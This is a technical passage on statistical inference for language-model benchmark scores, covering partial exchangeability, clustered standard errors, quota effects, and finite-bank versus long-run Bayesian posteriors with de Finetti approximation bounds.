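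De Finetti introduced *partial exchangeability* for such cases. *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences* (Di Cecco, 2009) gives the example of people divided into women and men, where only people of the same sex are exchangeable. In the finite version, each group has its own urn, and the evaluator has a joint probability distribution over the contents of all the urns.

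For passages and templates, it is natural to add that whole groups are exchangeable with one another. Donald and Swanson (2025), in *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays*, put the results in an array with one row per group. The joint probability must stay the same when the items within any row change places, and also when entire rows change places. If the rows and the number of rows both continue without end, a two-level version of de Finetti's theorem holds. For pass/fail items, it says that

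$$\theta_1,\theta_2,\ldots \mid G \ \text{ are independent draws from } G,\qquad X_{ij}\mid\theta_i \ \text{ are independent flips with rate } \theta_i$$

Here θᵢ is the model's success rate on group i, Xᵢⱼ is the result of item j in that group, and G is the unknown distribution of success rates across groups. Donald and Swanson illustrate this with a broken souvenir machine that mangles every penny it presses. Each penny has its own bias, and the machine has general tendencies. Flipping one penny many times reveals its bias, but learning much about the machine requires flipping more pennies.

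When items come in groups, a benchmark can run out of items within a group or run out of groups. A program can produce endless variants of one arithmetic template, but someone has to write each new template. Some groups form a fixed list, and it is hard to imagine a larger population they could come from. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) treats MMLU's 57 subjects as exchangeable blocks in a sensitivity check, but warns that this changes the sampling population and does not make the subjects a random sample of all knowledge. An evaluator who only cares about these 57 subjects needs exchangeability only within each subject.

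### Clustered standard errors

The usual error bar is too narrow for a super-population of groups because it leaves out the covariance between items in the same group. Miller recommends adding it back. With rᵢ for the result of item i and r̄ for the score, the clustered standard error is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\ \sum_{i\ne j}(r_i-\bar r)(r_j-\bar r)$$

where the inner sum covers pairs of items in the same group. A pair adds a positive amount if both results are above average or both are below. If results within groups are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel and the usual error bar returns.

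Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without, so those questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, they were 0.51 and 0.46.

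*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) connects this formula to partial exchangeability. A regression with one random effect per group assumes that every pair of items within a group has the same covariance, and it agrees with Miller's formula when that assumption holds. The two methods can disagree if some passages have nearly duplicate questions and others don't, so comparing their results is a useful check. In simulations with 250 groups, clustering multiplied the standard error by about 1.4 to 2.1, depending on group size and how strongly results within a group were related.

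None of this applies if the evaluator ran the whole bank and cares only about the passages in it, because the evaluator is then not generalising to other passages.

### Concentrating items in fewer sources

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing a fixed number of items from fewer groups. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. Qiu used 20 variants of each of 250 templates, which come from 100 original questions. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every problem 64 times. Qiu then simulated evaluations of 100 problems with 16 attempts each, keeping the mix of difficulty levels constant. The simulations ranged from 100 templates with one problem each to 10 templates with 10 problems each.

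For each design, Qiu drew 1,000 such evaluations and recorded how often the nominal 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool. The table gives the results for the full pool. The last column uses a cluster bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling whole templates from the evaluation.

| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, usual interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
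|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, while the actual spread of scores more than tripled. Qiu also set aside 15 of the original questions as a pilot and repeated the test on templates from the other 85, where coverage fell from 0.99 to 0.54.

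A short calculation explains most of the fall. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two problems from the same template, and let each template supply g problems. Each problem then has g − 1 companions that move with it, so the variance of the score is larger than for independent problems by the factor

$$1+(g-1)\rho$$

The pilot estimate of ρ was 0.74. With ten problems per template, the factor is 7.66, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the interval should be about 2.8 times as wide. Widening the intervals in this way brought coverage on the concentrated designs back to between 0.93 and 0.98. The correction worked less well for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

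Finite pools matter here too. The actual ratio between the standard deviations at 10 × 10 and 100 × 1 was 3.52 on the held-out questions, well above 2.8. Because the 100 × 1 design draws a large share of the available templates without replacement, its scores are unusually stable and its coverage was above 95%. With finite-population corrections, Qiu predicted a ratio of 3.49.

Qiu's other test used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and the published results of 129 submissions. With 40 tasks drawn at random from the 500, the usual intervals had a coverage of 0.95, as they should under random selection, even though the tasks come in groups. When all 40 tasks came from a single repository, coverage fell to 0.83. Results from ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the typical increase in spread to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from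 at least two repositories.

The effect is smaller than on GSM-Symbolic because tasks from the same repository have much less in common. Differences between repositories accounted for about 3% of the variance in a typical submission's results, and about 1% after Qiu adjusted for difficulty. Five tasks from each of eight repositories gave slightly more stable scores than 40 random tasks, because only ten repositories had enough tasks to qualify and the design covered most of them.

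The cluster bootstrap did very badly on SWE-bench, with coverage of 0.53 with two repositories and 0 with only one. When there is only one repository, there are no other groups to resample, so the evaluator has to estimate the variation between groups from earlier results or a pilot.

Qiu also warns that a good fit does not show that items share a source. On MATH-500, coverage was 0.58 when draws came from a changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels. The same correction raised it to 0.95, but keeping the mix fixed raised it to 0.99. The changing mix had caused the low coverage, and an evaluator can control the mix by stratifying.

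### Construction quotas and the model that always says yes

Even a random sample doesn't make the bank extendible. Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes/no questions, and its makers chose exactly 50 with the answer "yes" and 50 with the answer "no", probably so that a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. If the evaluator knows that a model always says yes, they also know its total before running the benchmark, because it will pass the 50 "yes" items and fail the other 50.

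In random order, the results are exchangeable, like draws without replacement from an urn holding 50 passes and 50 fails. Any two results have a correlation of −1/99. Because this correlation is negative, the results can't be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence. It is also the lowest correlation possible for 100 exchangeable outcomes, so the sequence can't be extended by even one item and remain exchangeable.

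If the makers had instead flipped a fair coin to decide each answer, the results would be independent fair flips and the sequence could continue forever. The number of passes would then vary with a standard deviation of 5, a variation that the quota removes.

Most models are less extreme. Suppose a model passes "yes" items at rate a and "no" items at rate b, and the results are independent given those rates. For two items in random order, the covariance works out as

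$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)=\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)-\frac{E[(a-b)^2]}{396}$$

The first term is the evaluator's uncertainty about the overall rate, and the second is the effect of the quota. For the model that always says yes, a is 1 and b is 0 with certainty, so only the quota term remains, and it equals −1/396. For a model with rates near 80% and 70%, uncertainty of more than about half a percentage point in the overall rate outweighs the quota term. A quota therefore matters when the model's results depend heavily on the feature that the makers balanced and the evaluator knows that they do.

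However, a bank with positive covariance may not be extendible. *Characterising Exchangeability by Correlations* conjectures that a finite sequence is extendible whenever the covariance is non-negative for every suitable function of the outcomes. For pass/fail items, this condition only requires the ordinary covariance to be non-negative, and the earlier example of a model that passes either none or exactly two of three items refutes the conjecture.

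Under partial exchangeability, the evaluator can avoid the quota by treating "yes" items and "no" items as two separate sequences, each of which can continue without end. The model that always says yes has a success rate of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. But to forecast a score on new items, the evaluator must also specify what proportion of them will have the answer "yes". If the proportion is 80%, this model will score about 80%, and its benchmark score of 50% would be misleading.

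### How rare extendible models are

Wood (1992), in *Binomial Mixtures and Finite Exchangeability*, asked how likely a randomly chosen exchangeable law for n pass/fail outcomes is to be the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence. Such a law consists of n + 1 probabilities, one for each possible number of passes. "Randomly chosen" means that every set of n + 1 probabilities adding up to 1 is equally likely. A review under the same title, *Binomial mixtures and finite exchangeability* (1993), gives the extendible share as

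$$(n!)^n\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{(2k-1)!}$$

The share is 2/3 for two outcomes, 30% for three, 9% for four, 2% for five and about 2 in 100 million for ten.

Wood's result shows that extendibility is a strong extra assumption, which exchangeability alone does very little to support. It doesn't mean that real evaluations almost never satisfy the infinite model, because nobody chooses a prior at random. A random choice might make 70 passes very likely and 71 almost impossible, while most evaluators would give neighbouring totals similar probabilities. The uniform distribution over totals, for example, is extendible at every n.

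One can compute whether a finite model of N items extends to a given longer length. This means finding non-negative probabilities for the totals of the longer sequence that reproduce the original model when N items are drawn from that sequence without replacement. Di Cecco gives a linear program for the grouped version of this problem.

Running a whole bank gives only one total, so the data can't settle whether its items are infinitely exchangeable. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) looks for signs of positive dependence in MMLU results and likewise states that one finite benchmark cannot prove infinite exchangeability. The evaluator's best evidence is usually a description of how the makers built the bank, including any quotas or filters, and whether the same process could produce another batch.

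### Signs to look for

| What the evaluator finds | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Random draw from the whole bank, with no missing results | Forecasts for the rest of the bank, whatever its order or grouping |
| Curated subset | The curation method's own estimate, if it has worked on models of similar strength |
| Results that drift with position in a fixed order | A score for the items run; a random redraw before any claim about the bank |
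| Items that the model saw in training | Claims about a bank sampled at random, but not about new items |
| Many groups that resemble a draw from a larger set | Claims about new groups, with clustered standard errors |
| Only a few groups | Claims about new groups only with outside data on how much groups differ |
| A quota closely tied to the model's results | A finite model of the bank, or a separate infinite model for each category |
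| A quota with little relation to the results | The infinite model as an approximation, if nothing else fixes the total |
| Negative covariance in the evaluator's model | The finite model only |
| Positive covariance in the evaluator's model | No conclusion about extendibility without further evidence |
| No known constraint on the total, and a process that could supply more items | Both the finite and the infinite model |

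## Computing the finite and infinite posteriors from the same results

Suppose an evaluator shuffles a bank of 500 items and runs the first 200, and the model passes 150 of them. No quota fixes the number of passes in the bank, and the process that produced the bank could have produced more items, so the evaluator treats the results as the start of an infinitely exchangeable sequence. The same prior and data then give two posteriors. The finite-horizon posterior is the distribution of T/N, the pass fraction over all 500 items, and the infinite-population posterior is the distribution of θ, the long-run pass rate.

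The calculations below assume that each item has one fixed outcome, which the evaluator learns by running it. This is true of a model that always gives the same answer to a given item. For other models, T/N is the score from one complete run of the bank, and the evaluator has seen 200 results from that run so far.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) have a different target, the model's success probability on each question. Both compute a posterior for that probability, so some uncertainty remains after the evaluator has run every question once. They update the posterior for each question using only the attempts at that question, so after 200 questions have been run, the other 300 keep their priors. The evaluator can learn about unrun questions only if the statistical model includes something the questions share, which here is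 θ.

### The mean

Let U be the number of passes among the m = N − n items not run, so that T = s + U. Given the results, each unrun item passes with a probability equal to the posterior mean of θ, written θ̂ here. The expected value of U is then mθ̂, and

$$E\!\left[\frac{T}{N}\,\Big|\,s\right]=\frac{s+m\hat\theta}{N}=\frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{s}{n}+\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\hat\theta$$

Bassetti derives this finite-horizon estimate, for numerical scores in general, as the one with the smallest expected squared error. It is an average of the observed score and the usual Bayes estimate θ̂, weighted respectively by the shares of the bank that the evaluator has and hasn't run. When n = N, it equals the observed score and the prior has no influence. As N grows with n fixed, it approaches θ̂.

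With a uniform prior on θ, the usual estimate in the example is 151/202, or 74.75%. The estimate for the bank is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 74.75%, or 74.85%. The difference of a tenth of a percentage point is of no practical importance, but the two estimates differ more when the sample is small. After 9 passes in 10 items from a bank of 20, the usual estimate is 83.3% and the estimate for the bank is 86.7%.

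### The distribution of the items not run

If the evaluator knew θ, U would have a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m flips. Averaging that binomial over the posterior for θ gives the *beta-binomial* distribution. For a Beta prior with parameters a and b,

$$P(U=u\mid s)=\binom{m}{u}\frac{B(a+s+u,\;b+n-s+m-u)}{B(a+s,\;b+n-s)}$$

where B is the beta function, the integral of x^(p−1)(1 − x)^(q−1) from 0 to 1 for arguments p and q. With a uniform prior, this simplifies to a ratio of counts:

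$$P(T=t\mid s)=\binom{t}{s}\binom{N-t}{n-s}\Big/\binom{N+1}{n+1}$$

If an evaluator runs two items from a bank of four and one passes, the formula gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for totals of 1, 2 and 3 passes across the bank. Fixing θ at the observed 50% and letting the other two items pass or fail independently would give 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The beta-binomial distribution is wider because the two unrun items share an unknown θ and so tend to pass or fail together.

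Simulation gives the same answer without the formula. In the 500-item example, the evaluator draws θ from Beta(151, 51), then draws U from a binomial distribution with 300 trials and success rate θ, and records both θ and (150 + U)/500. After many repetitions, the recorded values of θ approximate the infinite-population posterior, and the recorded fractions approximate the finite-horizon posterior.

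### The variance ratio

Write v for the posterior variance of θ. The pass fraction among the unrun items, U/m, varies because θ is uncertain and because the items would scatter around θ even if it were known. These two contributions add:

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{U}{m}\right)=v+\frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{m}$$

Under a uniform prior, the two parameters of the Beta posterior sum to n + 2, and for any such distribution E[θ(1 − θ)] equals (n + 2)v. The unrun items make up m/N of the bank, and the rest is known. Multiplying by (m/N)² therefore gives

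$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{T}{N}\right)=\frac{m^2}{N^2}\left(v+\frac{(n+2)v}{m}\right)=v\,\frac{(N-n)(N+2)}{N^2}$$

The ratio of the two variances doesn't depend on how many items passed. In the example it is 300 × 502/250,000, or about 0.60. The standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points for θ and 2.4 for the bank's pass rate.

The pass fraction of the 300 unrun items alone has a standard deviation of 3.9 points. This is more than for θ, because the fraction would vary by chance even if θ were known. The bank average is the least uncertain of the three because 40% of its results are already known. Setting θ to exactly 75% and simulating the unrun items would give the bank average a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, because that leaves out the uncertainty about θ.

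The difference matters most for thresholds. Suppose a buyer requires a pass rate of at least 70%. The probability that the model falls short is about 6% if the requirement applies to θ, but about 2% if it applies to these 500 items.

The next table uses the same 150 passes in 200 items but varies the size of the bank. The infinite-population posterior is the same in every row, with a mean of 74.75% and a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

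| Bank size N | Share run (n/N) | Mean for the bank | Standard deviation for the bank (points) | Relative to θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 74.75% | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 74.78% | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 74.80% | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 40% | 74.85% | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 50% | 74.88% | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| 250 | 80% | 74.95% | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| 202 | 99% | 75.00% | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 100% | 75.00% | 0 | 0 |

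If an evaluator runs no more than about 10% of the bank, reporting the wrong posterior changes the width of the error bar by at most about 5%, which few readers would notice. If the evaluator runs half the bank, the error bar for θ is 41% wider than the correct one for the bank.

For a general Beta prior, a + b replaces the 2:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T/N)}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}=\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(1+\frac{a+b}{N}\right)$$

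The first factor comes from the items already run, and the second depends on the strength of the prior. With enough prior information, the ratio can exceed 1. In the 200-of-500 example, this happens when a + b is more than about 333, which is a prior worth more than 333 items. An evaluator with such a prior already knows θ well but still doesn't know how the model will score on the remaining 300 items. The bank average is less uncertain than θ with a uniform prior and at least two items run, but not with every prior.

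### Why the bank size drops out of the next prediction

The evaluator could also put the prior on the bank's total T instead of θ, treating every total from 0 to N as equally probable. Iglesias and colleagues point out that this gives the same posterior for T as a uniform prior on θ. The forecast for the next item also doesn't depend on N.

To see why, remove one item at random from the bank. The remaining N − 1 items contain t passes if the full bank had t and the removed item was a fail, or if the full bank had t + 1 and the removed item was a pass. The probability of this is

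$$\frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{N-t}{N}+\frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{t+1}{N}=\frac{1}{N}$$

for every t from 0 to N − 1. The total for the smaller bank is therefore uniform as well. Repeating the step down to n + 1 items makes s and s + 1 passes equally probable, which is the condition under which the rule of succession is exact. The next item passes with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 151/202 in the example, whether the bank has 201 items or a million.

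Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this rule only for the infinite case. The English philosopher C. D. Broad extended it to finite populations in 1918. Zabell (1989) illustrates the need for the finite version with a study of ravens that tags each bird after recording its colour, so that nobody counts the same raven twice.

The prediction also does not depend on N under another common prior, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *Natural Induction*, show that the next item then passes with probability (s + 1/2)/(n + 1). In the example this is 74.88% instead of 74.75%. They warn that answers can be very sensitive to the prior, as they are in very small samples. After one failure in a bank of two items, the other item passes with probability 1/3 under the uniform prior and 1/4 under the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior.

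N drops out because the priors for banks of different sizes agree. If an evaluator rules out a total of zero and considers every total from 1 to N equally probable, the prediction depends on N. After one failure, the next item passes with probability (N + 1)/(3(N − 1)), which is 1 for a bank of two, 0.41 for a bank of ten, and close to 1/3 for a very large bank.

### Ericson's theorem and other kinds of score

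Bassetti's weighted average needs only a posterior mean for the next item, which doesn't have to come from a Beta prior. In 1969, the statistician W. A. Ericson studied posterior means that are a linear function of the observed average. Iglesias and colleagues cite his theorem for the fact that the prior mean and variance of the population total then determine the line. For exchangeable pass/fail items, this works out as

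$$\hat\theta=w\,\frac{s}{n}+(1-w)\,\mu_0,\qquad w=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where μ₀ is the prior probability that an item passes and ρ is the prior correlation between two items. The uniform prior has μ₀ = 1/2 and ρ = 1/3, so w is n/(n + 2), and the formula is again the rule of succession.

With a lower correlation, the evaluator learns less from each result, and the two posterior means can differ more. Suppose earlier experience suggests a pass rate of 60%, with a correlation of only 0.01. After 150 passes in 200 items, w is about 0.67 and the usual estimate is 70.0%. For the bank of 500, the estimate is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 70.0%, or 72.0%. The bank estimate is higher because the prior lowers the estimate only for the 300 unrun items, while the results for the other 200 are already known.

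For pass/fail items, the line also determines the whole prior distribution of the total. So an evaluator who treats the sequence as infinite and always combines the prior mean and the data in this way has chosen a Beta prior, perhaps without realising it.

Many benchmarks award marks on a scale instead of a pass or fail. Banerjee (2023), in *Finite Population Survey Sampling*, works through the case of normally distributed scores with unknown mean μ and variance σ². If the prior for μ is worth n₀ items, then for a known σ²

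$$\operatorname{Var}(\mu)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n+n_0},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{bank average})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n+n_0}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(1+\frac{n_0}{N}\right)$$

The ratio has the same form as for pass/fail items, with n₀ in place of a + b. As n₀ approaches zero, the variance for the bank becomes (1 − n/N)σ²/n. The factor 1 − n/N is the finite population correction of classical survey sampling, which treats the scores in the bank as fixed and only the selection as random. When σ² is also unknown and has a vague prior, Banerjee obtains the same numerical results as the classical theory but can interpret them as probabilities about the bank average.

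The classical formula is also a good shortcut for pass/fail items. In the 200-of-500 example, √(0.75 × 0.25 × 0.6/200) gives 2.4 points, which matches the exact calculation after rounding. Banerjee's results require a selection that doesn't depend on the items' scores, such as a random shuffle.

If a grader sorts answers into several categories, such as correct, partly correct and wrong, the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution replaces the beta-binomial and describes the counts in all categories together. Lo (1986), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Sampling a Finite Population*, shows that if the whole bank has this prior, the counts for the unrun items also have a Dirichlet-multinomial distribution after the evaluator has seen the sample. The update is as simple as in the pass/fail case, because each observed result adds one to the count for its category.

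### The distance between the two posteriors

Bassetti also bounds the gap between the two posteriors as whole distributions. The measure is the Wasserstein distance. For pass/fail items, imagine pairing every possible value of T/N with a value of θ so that each side keeps its own posterior distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average difference within pairs that any such pairing can achieve. If outcomes fall into c categories, the bound is

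$$W\le\frac{c}{4\sqrt{N-n}}+\frac{n}{N}$$

With more than two categories, the difference within a pair is the total variation distance between two sets of category frequencies.

For 200 of 500 pass/fail items, the bound is 2/(4√300) + 0.4, or about 0.43. The actual distance is about 0.005, or half a percentage point. The bound is nearly 80 times too large, so an evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the two posteriors might differ by 43 percentage points on average.

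Most of the slack is in the n/N term. Bassetti's proof splits the bank into the items run and the items not run. For the items run, it allows the largest possible difference between the observed frequencies and the unknown distribution, 1, as if the model could pass every observed item and still have a θ of zero. Under the posterior, the average difference between θ and the observed 75% is about 0.024. Using this value and the actual scatter of the unrun items in the same argument lowers the total from 0.43 to about 0.022. A factor of about four remains because the argument compares each T/N with the θ that generated its unrun items, while the Wasserstein distance uses the best possible pairing.

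Bassetti's bound holds for every prior and every set of results, so an evaluator can calculate it before running anything. It is more informative for very large banks. With 200 items from a bank of 20,000, the bound is about 0.014, although the actual distance is about 0.0001. For a bank of 202, the bound is 1.34, which is useless because the distance can never exceed 1.

The square root in the first term is also pessimistic for ordinary priors. In *On the rate of convergence in de Finetti's representation theorem*, Mijoule, Peccati and Swan (2016) show that the Wasserstein distance between the average of M pass/fail outcomes and θ can shrink in proportion to 1/M, and they give explicit constants. This rate holds if θ has a smooth density that meets a mild condition, as Beta densities do.

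Their theorem also applies after the evaluator has seen some results, because the posterior for θ then acts as the prior for the unrun items. With the Beta(151, 51) posterior, their upper bound on the distance between U/m and θ is about 6.7/m. For 19,800 unrun items, their bound is 0.0003, while the square-root term in Bassetti's bound is 0.0036.

No bound of order 1/M can hold for every prior. If an evaluator is certain that θ is 0.75, the average of M outcomes still scatters around 0.75 by an amount proportional to 1/√M. Mijoule and colleagues construct examples for every rate between 1/√M and 1/M. All these results assume that θ exists, so they don't cover a finite model with no infinite extension.

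### Targets other than the mean

An evaluator who grades essays from 0 to 10 may want to know the share of answers that score 3 or less. This share is a mean in which each item counts as 1 if its score is in that range and 0 otherwise. The estimate for the bank is therefore again the observed share weighted by n/N plus the predicted share for unrun items weighted by 1 − n/N.

The variance of the scores across the bank is more complicated to estimate because it depends on pairs of items. So does Gini's mean difference, the average gap between the scores of two items drawn from the bank with replacement. When the evaluator has run 40% of the bank, both scores are known for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs, only one is known for 48%, and neither is known for 36%. Bassetti's estimate of the mean difference uses the observed gaps for the first group and predicts the rest from the posterior, except that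 an item paired with itself has a gap of zero. The estimate of the variance also needs a term that combines observed and predicted scores, so a weighted average of the observed variance and the usual Bayes estimate isn't enough.

For pass/fail items, the finite and infinite variances have almost the same expected value. In the 200-of-500 example, the expected value is 0.1877 for the variance across the bank, (T/N)(1 − T/N), and 0.1878 for its infinite-population counterpart, θ(1 − θ). The estimate of the bank's variance has the same two limits as the estimate of its mean.

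The median has no comparable formula, since the median of a bank isn't a weighted average of the medians of its parts. Bassetti proves that the posterior for the bank's median approaches the posterior for the median of the unknown distribution as the bank grows. The proof assumes that the unknown distribution has a finite mean and a single median. A distribution can have more than one median. If half of the essays scored 4 and half scored 8, for instance, any number from 4 to 8 would be a median. For a bank of ordinary size, the evaluator can simulate scores for the unrun essays from the posterior predictive distribution, combine them with the recorded scores, and take the median of the completed bank. Repeating this many times gives the finite-horizon posterior for the median, and the evaluator can use the same simulated banks for any other summary.

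## Bounding the error when the finite model cannot be extended

Both posteriors in the previous section came from a prior on θ. For a bank with a quota there may be no such prior. An evaluator can still use a mixture of coin flips as an approximation, but needs to know how large the error could be. In 1980, Diaconis and Freedman bounded this error for probabilities assigned before anyone has seen a result. Evaluators mostly report predictions made after seeing results, and the error in those can be much larger.

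### The 1980 bounds

Take an exchangeable model of N outcomes, each in one of c categories, and look only at the first n. Diaconis and Freedman proved that some mixture of independent draws lies within a certain total variation distance of the model, which means that no event about those n outcomes differs in probability by more than that distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is at most

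$$\frac{cn}{N}\ \text{ for } c \text{ categories},\qquad\qquad \frac{n(n-1)}{2N}\ \text{ for outcomes of any kind}$$

The abstract of *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* gives figures twice as large because the paper measures distance on a scale from 0 to 2. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) also defines distance on the 0–2 scale, but prints the second bound in the form that is correct on the 0–1 scale. If two balls are drawn from an urn of 100 different balls, the same ball comes up twice with probability 1/100 with replacement, and never without replacement. The distance between the two ways of drawing is therefore 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, which equals n(n − 1)/2N. On the 0–2 scale it is 0.02, which exceeds the printed bound.

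For pass/fail items, c is 2 and the bound is 2n/N. With 50 items from a bank of 10,000, the bound is 0.01, so an evaluator who uses the right mixture of coins misstates the probability of any event about those 50 results by at most one percentage point. With 200 items from a bank of 500, the bound is 0.8, which is of little use because the distance can never exceed 1.

### Why the bounds hold

The proof compares draws with and without replacement. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes*, give a short version for the general bound. We write the N results on N balls and draw n times, returning each ball before the next draw. If no ball comes up twice, the draws have the same distribution as draws without replacement. Any two draws pick the same ball with probability 1/N, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws. The probability of a repeat is therefore at most n(n − 1)/2N,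 and the probability of any event differs by at most this amount between the two ways of drawing.

This is true for every urn, so it is also true after averaging over the urns the evaluator considers possible. Averaging the draws without replacement gives back the finite model, while averaging the draws with replacement gives a mixture of coins whose success rate has the evaluator's distribution for T/N, the pass fraction of the whole bank. We call this mixture the *matched infinite model*.

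For pass/fail items, most repeats add no error because drawing the same pass twice looks the same as drawing two different passes. The pass/fail bound therefore grows with n, while the general bound grows with n². Growth with n² is unavoidable when every outcome is distinct, for example if the evaluator records the full text of each answer. As Gavalakis and colleagues explain, no mixture of independent draws comes closer to drawing without replacement from an urn of N different balls than drawing with replacement does. For 50 draws from 10,000 different balls, the distance is about 0.115, just under the bound of 0.1225.

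### Sharper bounds from relative entropy

Relative entropy measures the difference between two models P and Q through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable P makes a record than Q does. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*, took a bound that A. J. Stam had proved in 1978 for a single urn and averaged it over urns, which cannot increase relative entropy. For the first n of N exchangeable outcomes and the matched infinite model, they get

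$$D\le\frac{(c-1)\,n(n-1)}{2(N-1)(N-n+1)}$$

Pinsker's inequality converts this into a total variation distance of at most √(D/2). The paper leaves out the 2, so its bound is true but 41% larger than necessary. The table compares the results for pass/fail items. The last column is the actual distance between a fair coin and an urn known to hold exactly half passes.

| Items run (n) | Bank size (N) | 1980 bound | 2024 bound | Half-and-half urn |
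|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The newer bound is at most a third of the older one in every row. For 200 items out of 500 it is no longer vacuous, but it still allows a large error, up to 26 percentage points.

An evaluator who knows something about the total number of passes can get a tighter bound. Johnson and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the contents of the urn and applies when n is at most N/2. For an urn of 500 balls, half of them passes, it gives 0.17 after conversion to a distance, and the actual distance is 0.12. If the total is uncertain, the evaluator can average the relative entropies for the different urns over the prior. The relative entropy tends to be larger when passes and failures are unevenly split. When the evaluator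 runs a small share of a large bank, it is about twice as large for a bank with a single pass as for a balanced one.

The gain is larger for graded answers. Marks from 0 to 10 give 11 categories, and for 50 items from a bank of 10,000 the 1980 bound rises to 0.055 while the 2024 bound rises only to 0.008. Gavalakis and colleagues prove relative-entropy bounds that don't depend on the number of categories, one of which is n(n − 1)/(2(N − n + 1)). For the same example, Pinsker's inequality converts this to a total-variation bound of 0.25. That is worse than the 0.12 from the 1980 bound that also ignores the number of categories, because Pinsker's inequality is too loose here.

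How useful these bounds look in practice depends on the formula. For 100 outcomes with slight negative correlation, Kerns and Székely concluded that the known bound gives little insight even for moderate samples. They used the exact form of the general bound, which is the probability of drawing some item more than once when sampling with replacement. For 13 draws from 100, that probability is 0.56. For pass/fail outcomes, the 2024 bound is 0.07 at the same sample size.

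All these figures are worst cases over priors. If an evaluator considers every total equally probable, the finite model is already a mixture of coins, so its distance from the nearest mixture is zero, even where the bounds allow a larger distance.

### From joint probabilities to the next prediction

The probability that the next item passes, given the results so far, is a ratio of two joint probabilities. If both are tiny, two models can give nearly the same value for each but very different ratios. On average, though, the difference between the ratios is small.

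Let x be the record of the first n results. Write p(x) for the probability of a pass on the next item under the finite model P, and q(x) for the same probability under the approximation Q. Let δ be the total variation distance between P and Q on the first n + 1 outcomes. For every record x,

$$P(x)\,[p(x)-q(x)]=[P(x,1)-Q(x,1)]+q(x)\,[Q(x)-P(x)]$$

because P(x)p(x) is P(x,1) and Q(x)q(x) is Q(x,1). The same identity holds for a fail, with 1 − p(x) and 1 − q(x) in place of p(x) and q(x). Take absolute values in both, sum over all records, and add the two inequalities. Since q(x) and 1 − q(x) add up to 1, this gives

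$$2\,E_P|p-q|\ \le\ \sum_{x,y}|P(x,y)-Q(x,y)|+\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

where y is the next result. A sum of absolute differences is twice the total variation distance, so the first sum is 2δ. The second is at most 2δ, because two models can't be further apart on n outcomes than on n + 1. Therefore

$$E_P|p-q|\le 2\delta$$

After 50 items from a bank of 10,000, the relevant distance is the one for 51 outcomes, again about 0.0025. The two predictions then differ by at most half a percentage point on average, and by more than 10 points in at most 5% of runs.

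Relative entropy gives a stronger result, because it adds up along a sequence. The relative entropy for the whole record is the sum of the expected relative entropies of the successive one-step predictions. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the predictions for the next item after i results. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each step gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}E_P\big[(p_i-q_i)^2\big]\le\frac{D}{2}$$

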